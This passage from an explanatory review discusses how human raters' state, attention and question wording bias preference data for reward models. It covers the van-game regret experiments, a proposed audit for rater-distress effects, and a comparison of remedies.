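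The third experiment changed only the question. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group said which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage them to judge paths by partial return, and a third group said which path reflected "better decision-making", to encourage them to judge paths by regret.

The table shows how often people chose the path that the intended rule favours.

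| Change | Intended rule | People (changed group, control group) | Control group's choices that fit the rule | Changed group's choices that fit the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers shown | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers shown | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
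| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the numbers and training people had large effects on partial return. The effect of rewording is less certain than the p-values suggest, because the significance tests treat each choice as separate evidence when each group had only nine people, who made about 50 choices each. In another follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. A question meant to encourage a third rule, which also counts good and bad luck, instead shifted choices significantly towards regret. Developers who reword a question therefore need to check that the new wording has the effect they intended.

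The researchers also excluded many people who misunderstood the game or failed an attention check, including 33 of the 60 in the main test of new questions. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the game. If so, the groups differed in more than the rule they followed.

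To test the learned reward, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a model to each group's choices, worked out how the van should drive to maximise the fitted values, and scored that driving under the game's real rules. In seven of the eight comparisons in the table, the changed group's choices led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test. In one of the seven, regret training followed by a new game, people's choices had not moved towards the rule, so closer conformity to the rule can't fully explain the results.

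The exception was the first experiment that trained people in partial return. Their choices fitted the rule much better, but the learned reward was poor. If a model assigns each move +1 instead of −1, every three-move path gains 6 points and all the comparisons between such paths stay the same, but the van now does best by driving around forever. Only pairs in which one path ends early can correct this error, and the dataset had too few that did. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons that could correct it. Even when people follow the assumed rule, the model can learn a wrong reward if the questions don't cover what it needs to learn.

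### Does this mould people to fit the model?

One objection is that people who have learned to answer as the model predicts will fit it better. This objection is strongest for the training experiments, because someone who reports which path has the higher score so far is only adding up points and may prefer the other path.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods change only how people express their underlying values, not the values themselves. This is a reasonable claim in the game, where the researchers set the value of every coin and sheep and could check the learned reward against those values. But because the values were assigned, the experiment can't show that training would leave a person's own values unchanged. Researchers have no known answer for how much a patient values comfort compared with a longer life, so they couldn't check whether training had changed it.

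The researchers also asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, so many people trained in partial return were evidently following a rule they only partly believed in. In every experiment, the control groups, who had learned neither rule, also made choices that fitted regret better than partial return. It would be simpler to assume regret in the model than to train people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that a developer may still want to use partial return because it is easier to compute with.

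Whether it is acceptable to influence how people state their preferences depends on what the developer wants to learn. Raters who judge replies on other people's behalf already follow written instructions, and teaching them to consider where a conversation is heading is similar. Such training is much harder to defend when the aim is to find out what frightened people want. If a developer trains frightened people to answer as they would when calm, the effect of fear disappears from the data. The model then fits its training data better but may be worse at predicting the choices of frightened people who haven't been trained. The experiments did not test the fitted models on untrained people's choices.

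Some raters also adjust their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who knew their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

### Distress among raters

Raters' working conditions can also affect their answers, even when no one intends it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that validate feelings immediately and unconditionally and delay practical help. A reward model would learn this preference as if it were a fact about good replies.

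Developers might hope that a large dataset would average such effects away. Suppose calm raters split 50–50 between a validating reply and a practical one, and a fifth of the comparisons come from distressed raters. If distress moves half of these raters 15 points towards the validating reply and the other half 15 points away from it, the effects cancel and the overall share stays at 50%. If it moves all of them towards the validating reply, the share choosing it is

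0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53%

Adding more raters from the same workplace only makes the 53% estimate more precise. In the Bradley–Terry model, this share gives the validating reply a lead of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12 points.

Training can enlarge this small lead. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour. If λ is the strength of that penalty, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of the validating reply, relative to the practical one, by e^(0.12/λ). With λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so an assistant that gave the two replies equally often before training gives the validating one 77% of the time afterwards. With λ = 1, the share is only 53%. These numbers are illustrative, and real training is rarely fully optimised.

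The shift survives averaging because it has a consistent direction, even if each rater's distress has a separate cause. When raters also share a bad week or a stressful batch of prompts, their answers become correlated, which creates a further problem. For groups of n raters whose answers have a correlation of ρ, the number of answers is worth less by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

If 1,000 raters are in groups of 200 and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, and the dataset is as informative as about 48 independent answers. The margin of error grows from 3 percentage points to 14, so a developer would be unlikely to notice a 3-point shift. Checking whether raters agree, or testing on held-out comparisons from the same raters, wouldn't help, because people under the same strain may agree on the wrong reply.

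Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could carry out on any chat model. It uses 200 prompts, with 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral factual matters, and situations on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software then measures features such as how early the reply validates the user's feelings, how closely it mirrors their emotional words, and the ratio

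(validating sentences + 1) / (sentences that redirect the user + 1)

The ratio of validating sentences to practical suggestions, with one added to each count, is 3 for a reply with five validating sentences and one suggestion, and 1 for a reply with two of each. If distressed raters influenced the model, the ratio should be high on prompts about trauma and loneliness but ordinary on factual prompts. Training for general warmth would raise it on all prompts.

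This hypothesis has no supporting data so far, and the audit alone could not confirm it. Deliberately training an assistant to be gentle with people in distress would produce the same pattern, and the user approval ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training might too. The planned pilot compares three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3. It can test whether the measurements are reliable, but GPT-4o labelled the model's new preference comparisons, so there were no human raters whose distress could have mattered. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge these limits and say that a causal claim needs data on individual raters or a controlled experiment.

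The direction of the proposed shift is also uncertain. A worn-out rater might just as easily prefer the shorter or more direct reply. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning half the raters to distressing material and half to neutral material, then giving them all the same pairs of replies at the end of the session. If each rater judged one pair, about 170 raters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 65%. The experiment would need careful ethical review because it deliberately exposes people to distress.

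Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say there is limited direct evidence about distress among people who compare replies. Most of the evidence they cite concerns content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent or abusive material under pressure and with little support.

The van experiments provide a little evidence on fatigue. Training people in regret had no effect after the switch to the space game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that mental fatigue explains this. After the switch, people trained in regret found it harder to focus than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and were less confident that they could work out the quantity they had learned (4.6 against 6.0). But 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale, and the control group's choices already fitted regret well, so training had less room to improve the fit.

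### Raters who miss what matters

A tired or distracted rater may overlook a dangerous sentence in an otherwise fluent reply. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting attention vary from one comparison to the next:

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × (value of A − value of B)

Here β is how much attention a person gives to the difference in value, and η is any habit unrelated to value, such as favouring the reply shown first. The earlier multiplier for choice consistency also scaled that difference, but it was the same for every pair.

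Suppose η is zero. Raters split 57–43 between two equally safe replies that differ by 0.3 points and get full attention (β = 1). They also split 57–43 between two replies that differ by 3 points because one contains a serious medical error, if the error is so hard to spot that β is 0.1. A standard reward model scores the replies in each pair as close in value. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases, because the choices depend only on the product of attention and value.

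Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is worth 2 points, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Raters easily notice C's faults when they compare it with B, but overlook most of the difference in the other pairs. As a result, 60% choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. A majority picks the better option in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores A at 0.98, B at 1.11 and C at 0. B comes first because it wins 64% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60%. This average is the Borda count, which also caused the trouble when calm and stressed choices were mixed.

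If one score per option were enough to explain people's choices, the log-odds of choosing A over C would equal the log-odds of choosing A over B plus the log-odds of choosing B over C. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chat models. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes broke this rule, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008), so no single set of scores can reproduce the votes exactly, although the misfit is small. The misfit could come from inattention or from pooling votes from different people on different prompts. The evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

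Recording how long raters take might help. In data from 25 people who made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle, answers took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. Response time therefore indicated the size of the difference, which a single choice barely does. But judging angles is much simpler than judging advice. A rater who misses a medical error may answer quickly and confidently, which would make the comparison look easy.

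Xing also calculates that the number of labels needed to tell which option is better grows with the inverse square of raters' attention, so halving attention roughly quadruples the labels needed. Giving raters more time or help with checking facts may cost less than hiring four times as many. Xing did not study emotion, but if fear or exhaustion reduces a rater's attention, the same calculation applies.

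### Other remedies

The table shows how these changes to elicitation, and four other remedies, deal with the four ways a model can fail.

| Remedy | Coverage shift | State-dependent preference | Noisier choices | Wrong assumption about value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training raters or rewording the question | No | May hide it | May reduce them | Can bring answers closer to the assumption |
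| Recording the rater's state | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asking again later | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Asking people who have lived through the situation | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Reporting uncertainty | Can warn of it | Can warn if the data include both states | Can show them | No |

Recording the rater's state is the most direct way to detect a preference that depends on it. The evidence that this would improve predictions is indirect, such as the link between dying patients' anxiety and their will to live, and doesn't involve reward models. The record is also of limited use unless the developer can tell what state a user is in when the assistant replies. Developers have to give some of the prompts to raters in both states to separate the effect of their state from that of the subject matter.

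Asking people again later, as the kidney studies did over two weeks, can help distinguish a wavering answer from a lasting change. A chat assistant could ask the next day whether its reply had helped. Claude users' ratings suggest that this would identify advice people regret, but not false beliefs they still hold. The second answer can also conflict with the first, as in the childbirth study, without showing which one to follow.

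People who have lived through a crisis can identify situations and replies that are missing from the training data, so they are a good source for correcting coverage shift. They are less reliable substitutes for people currently in a crisis, since even women who had given birth before changed their minds about anaesthesia when labour began.

Reporting uncertainty can help a developer recognize when not to trust a score, but it doesn't correct any of these failures. Estimating a range of scores for each reply has exposed a conflict between two groups of raters, but both groups were in the training data. If distressed people are missing from the data, the range can be narrow and wrong. The tests on scrambled summaries showed that unfamiliar material doesn't always trigger a warning either.

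None of the four additional remedies corrects a model that assumes the wrong value curve. To correct it, researchers need data on choices at several levels of stakes, preferably with real payment, and a formula flexible enough to fit those choices. Real payment is practical for lotteries but not for most medical choices, because researchers cannot give participants an illness to make a treatment decision real. The best available data on those medical choices come from patients who are already making the decision, provided that someone asks them before the outcome is known.
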